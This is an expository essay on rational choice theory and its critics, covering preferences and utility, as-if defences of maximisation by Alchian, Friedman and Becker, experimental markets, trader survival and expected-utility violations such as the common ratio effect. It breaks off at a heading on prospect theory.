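# Rational choice, behavioural economics and evolved rules of thumb

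## What do economists mean by rational choice, and who disputes it?

In economics, rational choice theory is a family of models in which people have consistent preferences and pick the best available option, given their beliefs. Economists use these models to work out how shoppers respond to a price rise, how much workers save for old age and what investors will pay to avoid risk. They also use the models to advise governments, on the view that a policy that gives people more of what they prefer makes them better off. Since the 1970s, psychologists and behavioural economists have gathered evidence that people often do not choose this way and instead rely on imperfect rules of thumb. Other researchers reply that these rules work well where people normally use them. Some go further and argue that evolution, culture and learning have tuned the rules until they come close to maximising.

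Much of the dispute over rational choice is about what words mean. "Rational" means less in economics than in ordinary speech, and "utility" has almost nothing to do with usefulness.

### Preferences and utility

Economists say that a person prefers one option to another if they rank it higher after taking everything relevant into account. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (Hausman, 2023) gives the example of Bonnie, who would like to go out with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say that Bonnie preferred to go out but kept her promise anyway, whereas an economist would say that she preferred to stay home, because her ranking already takes the promise into account.

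Economists require a person's ranking of options to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person likes one at least as much as the other. It is transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2018), in *Rationality in Economics*, define a rational person as someone whose preferences meet these two conditions. They add that someone whose preferences violate them has broken no law of logic and need not be irrational in a lawyer's or a psychologist's sense.

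The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and starts out holding cherries. They should be willing to pay a penny to swap the cherries for bananas, another to swap the bananas for apples, and a third to swap the apples for cherries. They end up with what they started with, three pennies poorer. Critics answer that anyone with a little foresight would refuse the first trade. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality, because being unable to rank two careers or two ways of life does not seem foolish. Hausman suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies, because people who cannot compare their options cannot choose between them for reasons.

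If a person's ranking of options is complete and transitive, one can give each option a number, called its utility, so that preferred options have higher numbers. Hausman imagines a woman who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line, and then numbers the lines. Any numbering that rises up the page will do, so 1, 2, 3 serves as well as 1, 50, 1,000. (With infinitely many options, the proof that such a numbering exists needs a further technical condition, continuity.) The word "utility" comes from an older theory, held by nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons, that people choose so as to maximise their happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), their twentieth-century successors kept the ranking but dropped the claim about happiness. When economists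 now say that someone maximised utility, they mean only that the person ranked no available option above the one they chose.

The ranking should also not depend on what else is on offer. A diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still pick fish when the pasta runs out. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Real diners' choices vary from one visit to the next, and the matching condition for such choices is regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the chance that the person picks one of the old ones. If someone orders fish on 40% of visits when the only other dish is steak, adding pasta to the menu may lower that figure but should never raise it.

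### Choosing under risk

Many choices have uncertain outcomes. Economists treat an uncertain option as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that add up to one. The probabilities may be known odds or the person's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

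EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A person who fits the model picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone's utility for an amount of money is its square root, and they can choose between a sure 40 and a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. The sure 40 has a utility of √40, about 6.3, so they take the 40, even though the coin toss pays 50 on average. They would prefer any sure amount above 25 to the coin toss, because √25 = 5.

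This caution is not a mistake. The square root rises more slowly as the amount grows, so the first 50 adds about 7.1 units of utility for this person and the next 50 only about 2.9. Daniel Bernoulli made the same observation about money in 1738. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper may not.

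Under risk, utility numbers represent more than the order of a person's preferences. Amounts of money and their square roots rank outcomes in the same order, but a person whose utility equalled the money, rather than its square root, would compare 50 with 40 and take the gamble. Changing the zero point or the unit of a utility scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not affect what the person should choose, but any other change may.

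In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification for multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results, rather than combining them in some other way. They derived the formula from conditions on preferences. A person's preferences must satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and the person must treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final odds. If all these conditions hold, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the person does.

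The independence axiom has been the most disputed. It requires that a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefer a mixture of A with some third lottery to the same mixture of B with that third lottery. Suppose the person who prefers a sure 40 to an even chance of 100 first faces a coin toss. On tails they get nothing, and on heads they get whichever option they picked. Tails brings the same result whatever they picked, so it shouldn't affect their choice, and they should prefer a 50% chance of 40 to a 25% chance of 100. The formula gives the same ranking (about 3.2 against 2.5). Many people in experiments switch their preference between pairs of this kind, which is part of the case for prospect theory, the model in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and weight probabilities unevenly.

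Continuity seems more than a technicality when one of the prizes is terrible. Hausman imagines a man who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture. Continuity implies that some gamble between the $100 and the torture, with a small enough chance of torture, is worth at least $10 to him. But it is not obviously irrational for him to prefer the $10 to any gamble that risks torture.

Economists use these axioms to predict what people will do and to recommend what they should do. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, distinguishes economists who care only about prediction, and who ought to drop the theory if its predictions fail, from those who regard it as an account of how a rational person ought to choose. Experiments can directly test the theory's predictions but are much less relevant to its recommendations. Children's mistakes in sums do not show that arithmetic is wrong, and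 Hausman defends transitivity in the same way.

### Consistency, selfishness and calculation

The core theory of rational choice assumes that people are consistent, but not that they are selfish or always calculating. Critics of economics usually attack the idea of a person who is all three.

The axioms do not restrict what people want. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) said that the people in his models might be "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". Hausman points out that parents buying shoes for a seven-year-old think about the child's feet and not their own welfare, yet their preferences can still be complete and transitive. People confuse rationality with selfishness because economists have usually assumed both. Dhami and al-Nowaihi note that a utility function can easily include other people's consumption as well as one's own,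 but that economists outside the behavioural field have seldom used one that does. Selfishness is an extra assumption, often a convenient one, and a test that refutes it does not show that preferences are inconsistent.

Becker (1976), in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, did not assume that people know they are maximising or can explain why they act as they do. He needed to allow for this because the calculations can be enormous. Dhami and al-Nowaihi give the example of a consumer who plans spending and saving over 40 years, with income either high or low each year and only two levels of consumption to choose between. The textbook method of working backwards from the last year could take up to 2⁴⁰ calculations, more than a trillion. Even over three years, when the number falls to eight, people in experiments do not work backwards. Economists who keep the model anyway usually defend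 it on as-if grounds, arguing that it may predict behaviour correctly without describing the process that produces it.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement, however, because almost any behaviour can be described in a way that meets it. In an example of Hausman's, Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, which breaks transitivity. But if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different things, his preferences are no longer circular and he counts as rational. Preventing this requires a rule about which differences a reasonable person may care about, and that rule has to come from outside the axioms. Becker faced the same difficulty. When a worker or a firm passed up an apparently profitable opportunity, he assumed that some hidden monetary or psychological cost made it unprofitable, and he admitted that this was "almost tautological". To keep the theory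 testable, he also assumed that underlying preferences stay stable over time and differ little between rich and poor or between societies. If preferences are fixed, a rise in price must reduce the quantity that people buy, which evidence could contradict.

### What choices reveal

From the 1930s some economists tried to study choice without making claims about what happens in the mind. Their method, revealed preference, infers people's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1938, started from the condition that if a woman chooses x when she could have had y, she never picks y and rejects x when both are available. If her choices from every set of options meet this condition, one can construct a complete and transitive ranking from them, and she acts as if she always picks the highest-ranked option available.

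The ranking summarizes a person's choices without showing how she made them, and some economists count that as a strength. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, give an example quoted by Econlib (2006), an economics website. If drug addicts' purchases satisfy the consistency conditions, some utility function fits those purchases, but this doesn't show that the addicts' brains have no separate functions at work. The same Econlib post criticizes economists who dismiss psychology altogether, arguing that if experiments show economists' assumptions about people's probability judgments are false, the models have no sound basis.

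*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a person who knows what would make them happy but, through some fault or misplaced habit, always chooses whatever makes them least happy. A utility function fits these choices because they are consistent, regardless of what is in the person's mind. An economist who treated that function as a measure of the person's welfare would rank the options in reverse order.

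Choices also depend on beliefs. In Hausman's example, Romeo takes poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so on a literal reading his choice revealed a preference for death over eloping. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against a recent revival of the theory and counts this argument from belief as one of the two objections philosophers raise most often. The objection doesn't affect most working economists, because they already make assumptions about beliefs when they infer preferences from market data. It does count against anyone who wants to define preference as choice.

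### Heuristics and fitness

A heuristic is a simple rule for choosing or judging that ignores part of the available information. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an employer who receives job candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading any. If the files always arrive in that order, the employer's choices are as consistent as any maximiser's, and an observer would infer a stable preference for people whose names begin with A. The observer could not distinguish this rule from careful deliberation using choice data alone.

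Other rules can be detected from the choices they produce. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that another on the list beats on both stars and price, then chooses among the rest. Suppose the traveller would choose hotel C over hotel A. Now add hotel B, which is cheaper than C and has more stars. The traveller rules out C, compares A with B, and chooses A. Adding B has raised the chance of choosing A from zero to one, which breaks regularity, although each step of the rule is sensible enough.

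In biology, fitness is the expected contribution of offspring to later generations, or the long-run growth rate of a type. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, explains why it is tempting to equate fitness with utility. Because preferences help to determine behaviour, an animal that prefers what is biologically good for it will tend to leave more offspring, and if the offspring inherit its preferences, those preferences spread. For something like food, the rankings by utility and by fitness may well coincide.

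Utility and fitness are different quantities, since utility represents what an individual wants and fitness counts descendants. A couple who decide against children may be maximising their utility while leaving no offspring. Schulz notes that in a species with culture, people can pick up preferences because they are popular or entertaining, even when those preferences do nothing for reproduction. The processes also differ, because a maximiser in the economic model finds the best available action, whereas selection improves existing traits in small steps and can stop at one that is better than similar traits but not the best possible. Evidence that evolution shaped human preferences would therefore not show that people maximise utility, still less fitness.

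### The positions in dispute

Defenders of the maximising model, Becker among the boldest, apply it to choices ranging from buying paint to choosing a spouse, and say it should be judged by its predictions. The heuristics-and-biases programme, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s, studies the rules that people use instead of optimising and the systematic errors that result. Dhami and al-Nowaihi, who support this programme, complain that economists usually defend rationality as plausible and convenient when they should test it.

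Gerd Gigerenzer and others who study ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment where it is used, view similar rules more favourably, encouraged by Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human calculation. They report settings in which a simple rule does as well as a complex statistical method. A stronger view is that evolved rules approximate maximisation. On this view, selection, culture and learning have shaped the rules so that following them does best on the whole, and they fail mainly in unusual conditions. The game theorist Robert Aumann calls this kind of behaviour rule rationality.

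## Can a maximising model be right about markets if it is wrong about minds?

According to the as-if defence, the maximising model can correctly predict how much less petrol people will buy after a tax rise even if it is wrong about how drivers decide. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Armen Alchian, Milton Friedman and Gary Becker each gave a reason to expect this. Alchian pointed to the survival of profitable firms, Friedman to the model's successful predictions, and Becker to the fact that people cannot spend more than they have.

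### Firms that survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by objecting to the idea that firms maximise profit. A firm facing an uncertain future cannot simply pick the action with the highest profit, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. If one project has a higher average return than another but also a wider spread, neither can be said to maximise profit, and the choice depends on which range of outcomes the owner prefers. So Alchian set the maximising firm aside and asked which firms stay in business. Firms survive if they make positive profits and disappear if they keep making losses, whatever mixture of reasoning and luck led to their decisions.

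Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the travellers still moving the next day will be on it, although none of them knew about the petrol. If someone moves the petrol to a second road, the traffic will shift there even though no traveller changes route. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a survey that they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm will use less labour, as the textbook predicts.

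On Alchian's view, long survival is poor evidence of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started.

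Alchian claimed only that surviving firms do better than their actual rivals, not that they maximise profit. In a race where everyone loafs, the fastest runner still wins. Firms can also survive without using the best method, because perhaps none of them has tried it. Trial and error may not find it either. Alchian compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may have to climb down before it can reach a higher one. If conditions keep changing, a firm cannot tell whether this year's method was better than last year's. He thought economists could predict the direction of change, meaning which kinds of firm would become more common after a tax or a wage rise. *One analogy can hide another*, a 2009 history of Alchian's article, notes that both evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of profit maximisation prize it. The defenders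 have to read more into it than Alchian wrote.

### Judging a model by its predictions

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used the survival argument for firms and also proposed a way to judge theories. He argued that no theory's assumptions describe the world fully, so the only sensible question is whether they are close enough for the purpose, and only the theory's predictions can settle that. His example was the formula for the distance a falling body covers, s = ½gt², which holds exactly in a vacuum. In air at about 15 pounds per square inch, the formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, so measuring the air pressure alone could not show which objects it suits.

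Friedman then considered the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree arrange themselves as if each one wanted as much sunlight as possible and knew the relevant physics. The hypothesis correctly predicts denser leaves on the south side of a tree, and the fact that leaves know nothing is no objection to it. An expert billiard player makes shots as if solving equations for the angles. We believe this because someone who couldn't reach roughly the same result would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms set prices and output as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and were maximising expected returns, because those that stray too far from this lose resources. He gave little weight to what business owners say about their own methods, and compared asking them to asking people in their eighties how they have lived so long.

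He put even more weight on the model's record of prediction than on survival, but he did not set that record out. He said the evidence was extremely hard to document because it was scattered through studies on other subjects, and he took economists' continued use of the hypothesis as indirect evidence of its worth. That part of the essay is weak, because a profession can go on using a model out of convenience or because everyone was trained on it.

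Friedman attached conditions that people who quote him tend to leave out. A hypothesis has to specify the circumstances in which it works, just as the falling-body formula has to exclude feathers. Success for one purpose also does not guarantee success for another. He wrote that assuming firms seek monopoly profits might correctly predict which industries adopt a common pricing system, but not whether a court would find letters proving a conspiracy. He also preferred the botanist's explanation of the leaves, that they grow where there is sun, to his own as-if version, because it belongs to a wider theory that has passed more tests. By that standard, an account of how people actually choose would be preferable to the maximising model if it predicted equally well over a wider range. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that readers have seriously misread the essay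 by overlooking its debts to other thinkers, including Max Weber and his idea of deliberately simplified "ideal types".

Bad billiard players drop out of tournaments and bad firms close, but a household that wastes half its grocery money keeps shopping. The survival argument therefore gives no reason to expect shoppers to maximise.

### Becker's random shoppers

Becker made a different argument in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), showing that demand would fall as price rises even if shoppers chose at random.

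Suppose a shopper has 100 to spend on apples and bread, which each cost 1 per unit, and divides the money at random, with every split equally likely. The shopper might buy 90 apples one week and 5 the next, but the average over many weeks is 50. If the price of apples doubles to 2, the shopper can buy at most 50, and the average falls to 25. A crowd of such shoppers would show the same fall in a single week, even though none of them is maximising anything.

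Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short general proof. Let I be the shopper's income, p the price of apples and α the share of income that happens to go on apples that week. The number of apples bought is

x = αI / p

and the average number over many weeks is ᾱI / p, where ᾱ is the average share. Becker assumed that every share was equally likely, which makes ᾱ one half and gives the 50 and 25 above. But any other pattern will do. If the shopper spends 30% on apples on average, purchases fall from 30 to 15. Peck adds that the averages are exactly those of a maximiser whose utility is x^ᾱ · y^(1−ᾱ), with y the amount of bread, because such a person always spends the same share of income on each good. An economist who saw only the averages could not tell the two apart. The weekly receipts would give the random shopper away, since someone who picks 90 apples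 one week and 5 the next from the same options has no consistent ranking.

Purchases fall from 50 to 25 partly because the shopper is poorer in effect. To remove this part of the fall, Becker supposed that the shopper's income rises just enough to pay for the old average basket at the new prices. That basket, 50 apples at 2 and 50 units of bread at 1, now costs 150. A random shopper with 150 buys 37.5 apples on average, still fewer than 50. Becker also considered inert shoppers, who go on buying whatever they bought before if they can afford it. With 150, those who used to buy 50 apples or fewer buy the same basket. The others can't afford their old baskets, and anyone who used to buy more than 75 apples has to buy fewer, because 75 is now the limit. Average purchases of apples fall here too. Becker concluded, in a passage quoted by the economics newsletter Fresh Economic Thinking, that falling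 demand follows from a principle that covers "a wide class of irrational behavior".

The reasoning about producers is closer to Alchian's. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), more methods of production cover their costs when the price is higher. Since firms cannot run losses for ever, this lets more of them stay in business, and output rises.

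Becker's result depends on shoppers' spending patterns staying the same when prices change. Suppose shoppers with 100 to spend take a high price as a sign of quality, so that when apples go from 1 to 2 the average share spent on them rises from 30% to 70%. They will then buy 35 apples instead of 30. The result also covers only costs that, like shop prices, shrink the set of things a person can do. Econlib gives the example of a pedestrian who can open his wallet or keep walking. The risk of a mugger makes opening the wallet more costly but rules out neither option, so a pedestrian who chooses at random will open it just as often as before. Many other costs that economists study, such as the risk of arrest or illness, also leave the set of options unchanged.

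The economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in the same year. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, report that he accepted the arithmetic but objected that Becker had not explained where prices come from. For Kirzner, prices move towards the level where supply equals demand because buyers and sellers whose plans fail make better plans next time. Shoppers who choose at random or out of habit never revise a plan. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think that results from laboratory markets have since answered this objection.

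### Markets in the laboratory

Vernon Smith began running markets with student traders in the 1950s and reported them in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). In the first market, he gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers a card each. Each buyer's card showed the most they could pay for a single unit, from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents. Each seller's card showed the least they could accept, over the same range. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Buyers called out bids, sellers called out offers, and anyone could accept a price at any moment. Economists call this a double auction.

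At a price of $2, six buyers can afford to buy and six sellers can afford to sell, so theory predicts six trades at about $2. In the first round of trading the average price was $1.80. By the fifth it was $2.03, with six trades. The textbook prediction was nearly right, even though nobody in the room had enough information to work out the equilibrium and there were only a couple of dozen people, far fewer than the textbook assumes. The result is probably the most widely replicated finding in experimental economics.

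Smith's traders were trying to gain. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced them with computer programs that made random bids and offers and had no memory or aims. Some of the programs had a budget constraint, which stopped them trading at a loss. A program buying a unit valued at $2.50 could bid any amount up to $2.50, and a program selling a unit that cost $1 could ask any amount above $1. Gode and Sunder measured each market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. Over five markets, human traders averaged about 98%, the constrained programs about 99%, and the unconstrained programs about 78%.

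Smith's numbers help to explain how random bidding can do so well. The buyer with a limit of $3.25 can make bids that the buyer with a limit of $1 cannot, so buyers who value the good highly tend to trade early, and so do sellers with low costs. The traders left over mostly have limits near $2, and they can only agree on prices near $2. Mistakes also lose little of the possible gain. The six best trades in Smith's market yield $7.50 in total, and replacing the buyer with a limit of $2 with the one with a limit of $1.75 reduces that by only 25 cents.

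So Kirzner's objection loses some of its force, since prices in these markets drift towards equilibrium without anyone planning better. But Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) that random programs settle near the equilibrium price when supply and demand are roughly mirror images, as in Smith's first market, and can miss it by a wide margin when they are not. Human traders find it in both cases, though even they need competition. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* describes markets in which nearly all the gains at equilibrium go to one side. Prices still converged when everyone was told each other's values and costs, whereas giving some traders market power consistently pushed prices away from equilibrium.

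A more basic limit is that the experimenters built correct valuations into the market by preventing each program from paying more than a unit is worth to it. A real budget stops shoppers from spending more than they have, but it doesn't stop them from paying $600 for a gym membership they will use twice. Random traders with correct values produce an efficient market, but this is little evidence about a market where people are wrong about what the goods are worth to them.

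### Experience and stakes

Defenders of the maximising model often say that people make mistakes in experiments because the tasks are unfamiliar and little money is at stake. They expect practice and real incentives to remove the errors.

The best-known support for the claim about practice comes from John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), which reports experiments at a sports memorabilia show in the United States. List gave people one of two collectable items at random for filling in a survey, then offered to swap it for the other. Since chance had decided who got what, about half should have wanted to swap. Researchers usually find far fewer, because people tend to value a thing more once they own it. Many attribute this endowment effect to loss aversion. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, close to the prediction, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors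 did. Among the visitors, 47% of frequent traders swapped, compared with 7% of the rest.

Frequent traders may have been less attached to things in the first place. To test this, List went back to some of the same people months later and found that those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. In a 2011 study he induced a random group to trade more and again found that trading experience had an effect. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard (2010) had some students practise in rounds where they were obliged to trade and others in rounds where trading was optional. The endowment effect later disappeared only among those who had been obliged to trade. Much of the effect may therefore have been a wariness of trading itself, which people lose once they have traded and come to no harm.

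So experience can correct particular errors, but it does not always do so. Michael Haigh and List (2005) compared students with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade on a series of bets. People who dislike losses will bet less if they see the results one at a time than if they see several together, because they notice more losses. The professionals showed this pattern more strongly than the students.

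In a second kind of market, Smith found that experience reduced price bubbles but did not always prevent them. In 1988 he, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had people trade an asset that paid an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and was worthless afterwards. The traders knew this, so they could calculate that the asset was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after every round. Prices still rose far above that value and then crashed. When the same people came back for a third market, the bubble had mostly gone. But in 2008 Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Smith brought bubbles back among experienced traders by changing the conditions, for example by giving them more cash and making the dividends more uncertain. What the traders had learnt in one market did not fully carry over to a slightly different one.

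For a long time experimenters could say little about very high stakes because they could not afford to offer them. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues addressed this in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023) by testing 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could offer bonuses worth more than a month's income. They tested four well-known errors, including neglect of base rates (judging how likely something is without regard to how common it is) and anchoring on irrelevant numbers. Students offered the large bonus spent about 40% longer on their answers but did only slightly better or no better at all, so laziness alone cannot explain the errors. An earlier review of 74 experiments by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth (1999) similarly found that payment helped where effort improved performance, as in tedious tasks, but that the most common result was no change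 in average performance. People who do not know that their answer is wrong have little reason to look for a different one.

### When a few people's errors move everyone

Economists have often argued that when some people keep making mistakes, their errors cancel out, or a clear-headed minority profits by correcting them. Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran argue in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005) that this depends on how people's choices affect each other. In some markets people gain by doing the opposite of what others do, so clear-headed people offset the mistakes, but in others people gain by doing the same as everyone else, so clear-headed people copy them.

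A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose that many sellers charge 20 and the amount of money in the economy then halves, so that the right price for all of them is 10. One seller in five fails to notice and goes on charging 20. The others know exactly what has happened and choose the most profitable price, which is

10 + b × (average price − 10)

where b says how far a seller should follow the rest. If b is 0, the others charge 10 and the average is 12. If b is 0.9, they have to stay near the crowd, and the average settles at about 17. If b is −0.9, they gain by undercutting the crowd, and the average is about 11. A fifth of the sellers made the same mistake in each case, yet in the second they held the average more than two thirds of the way back towards the old price, with everyone else behaving perfectly rationally.

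Fehr and Tyran found this pattern in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008), in which they announced a cut in the money supply to groups of people who were setting prices. When people earned more by going against the crowd, prices reached the new equilibrium almost at once. When they earned more by following the crowd, prices adjusted very slowly and people lost a good deal of income. Luba Petersen and Abel Winn (2014) have disputed how much of the delay in an earlier version of the experiment came from money illusion (thinking in face values instead of what money will buy) and how much from the difficulty of working out the new equilibrium. Under either explanation, the limited reasoning of some people slowed the whole group's adjustment.

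George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle* (1985) that errors too small for anyone to bother correcting can matter in total. A firm whose price is slightly wrong loses hardly any profit, but the number of units it sells may change a lot. For example, suppose a firm makes a product for 20 a unit and sells 100 − p units at price p. Its best price is 60, at which it sells 40 units. If a recession cuts demand to 90 − p, the best price falls to 55, at which the firm would sell 35 units and make a profit of 1,225. If it keeps its price at 60, it sells 30 units and makes 1,200. It loses only about 2% of its profit, which may be less than the cost of reprinting the catalogue, but its output falls by 10 units instead of 5. If most firms do the same, the recession is much deeper than it would be if they all maximised exactly, even though each firm is very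 nearly maximising.

Akerlof and Yellen's argument is a problem for the claim that the model need only be roughly right about individuals, because a model can be roughly right about each firm's profits and still be badly wrong about a whole economy's output.

### Do mistaken traders go broke?

Alchian's survival argument ought to be strongest in financial markets, because traders with wrong beliefs lose money to traders with right ones. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, think models of asset prices can reasonably assume that traders who handle probabilities badly will soon disappear or be too few to matter, but they stress that this is an empirical claim that has to be tested against market data. They and Alvaro Sandroni have worked out the conditions under which theory supports it.

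Imagine two traders who repeatedly bet all their wealth on a fair coin, each dividing it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. Ann correctly puts half on each. Bob thinks heads has a 60% chance and puts 60% on heads. After a head, Bob's wealth rises by a fifth relative to Ann's, and after a tail it falls by a fifth. A head and a tail together leave him with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what he had relative to her. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, his wealth relative to hers is about 13% of its starting level, and in the long run it shrinks towards zero.

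Both traders in this example save at the same rate, much as in the case Blume and Easley studied in 1992. They found that traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Ann does, win. If nobody follows that rule, the trader with the most accurate beliefs need not win. A trader who underestimates risk, for instance, may hold more shares than is wise and grow richer on average than a more careful one, a possibility Bradford De Long and colleagues explored in 1991. Sandroni (2000) let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, those with accurate predictions do end up with the wealth.

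Blume and Easley's 2006 paper *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* shows how patience and accuracy trade off. Let β be a trader's discount factor, the weight put on next year relative to this year. Let D measure how far the trader's probabilities q are from the true ones p:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The traders who survive are those with the highest value of ln β − D. Bob's error gives him a D of about 0.02. If his discount factor is 0.97 and Ann's is 0.95, he will outlast her even though she is right about everything, because he saves enough to make up for his bad bets. The theorem also requires complete markets, meaning that traders can insure against or bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, the selection of accurate traders can fail altogether.

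The process is also slow. If each toss of the coin stands for a year, Bob still has about an eighth of his original relative wealth after a century, and new people with his beliefs enter the market every year with their wages. So even where the theorem applies, a market may contain many people with wrong beliefs at any given date.

### What a correct market prediction supports

Becker's shoppers make it hard to infer how people choose from how markets behave. If careful maximisers, creatures of habit and people choosing at random all buy fewer apples when the price rises, then that drop in purchases is no evidence for any one of the three. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro, in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011), call the as-if defence "weak" partly on these grounds, after surveying six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis. To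 support the maximising model, an experiment has to test a prediction that random choice does not share, such as that a person's choices will be consistent from one budget to the next.

Shalizi goes further, arguing that if the result does not depend on assuming maximisation, that is a reason to stop relying on the assumption. Becker, he says, gets the logic backwards by treating the result as permission to carry on as before. The result comes from the budget and the rule that loss-making firms close, and both are facts about institutions. This seems right for the slope of a demand curve. But economists also use the maximising model to predict other things, such as how people will insure or save, and a model of unthinking shoppers gives no guidance on those.

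Blume and Easley argue that an economist's theory of choice should be judged by how well it explains markets and other social outcomes. A psychologically more accurate theory, they say, might be too complicated for that purpose or might need data that nobody can collect outside a laboratory. Their test is a fair one for prediction, and the maximising model's results on it are mixed. The model does well for goods that people buy often and use up quickly, in competitive markets where they know what the goods are worth to them. It has done worse for assets that people buy to resell and for prices that each firm sets by watching the others.

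A model that is wrong about individuals is unreliable for judging whether people are better off, even if it predicts markets perfectly. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue that an economist who relaxes the assumption of rationality can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal. Suppose the price of apples rises from 1 to 2 for the random shoppers described earlier. An economist who treats their average purchases as the choices of a maximiser will correctly predict the fall from 50 apples to 25. The economist will also calculate from the same demand curve that the price rise has cost each shopper the equivalent of about 35 in money. That figure is meaningless, because the shoppers never bought apples according to how much they wanted them.

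## In which experiments do people fail to maximise utility?

Total purchases cannot distinguish maximisers from random shoppers, so researchers have to follow individual people through several choices. Most of the well-known experiments of this kind test expected utility, and people depart from it in regular ways. A smaller group of experiments tests the weaker claim that a person's choices fit some utility function, and people's choices match this claim much more closely.

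### The common ratio effect

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. At the time, 3,000 was about a month's income for an Israeli family. Of the 95, 80% chose the certain 3,000. The same people also chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which is why economists call the switch the common ratio effect.

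Expected utility forbids the switch, however cautious or bold the person is. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Then someone who takes the sure 3,000 must have

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and someone who prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 must have

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. Since 80% made one choice and 65% made the other, at least 45% must have made both.

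The French economist Maurice Allais devised a related test in 1953. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave a version of it to 156 money managers, who chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. The first bet paid $25,000 whatever happened. The second paid $25,000 if the index gained less than 30 points, nothing if it gained 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it gained more. Most of the managers (68%) chose the first bet. They then saw the same two bets without the $25,000 for a gain of less than 30 points, and 77% chose the second. Removing the same prize from both bets should not change which is better, yet 53% of the managers switched from the first bet to the second.

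### Prospect theory

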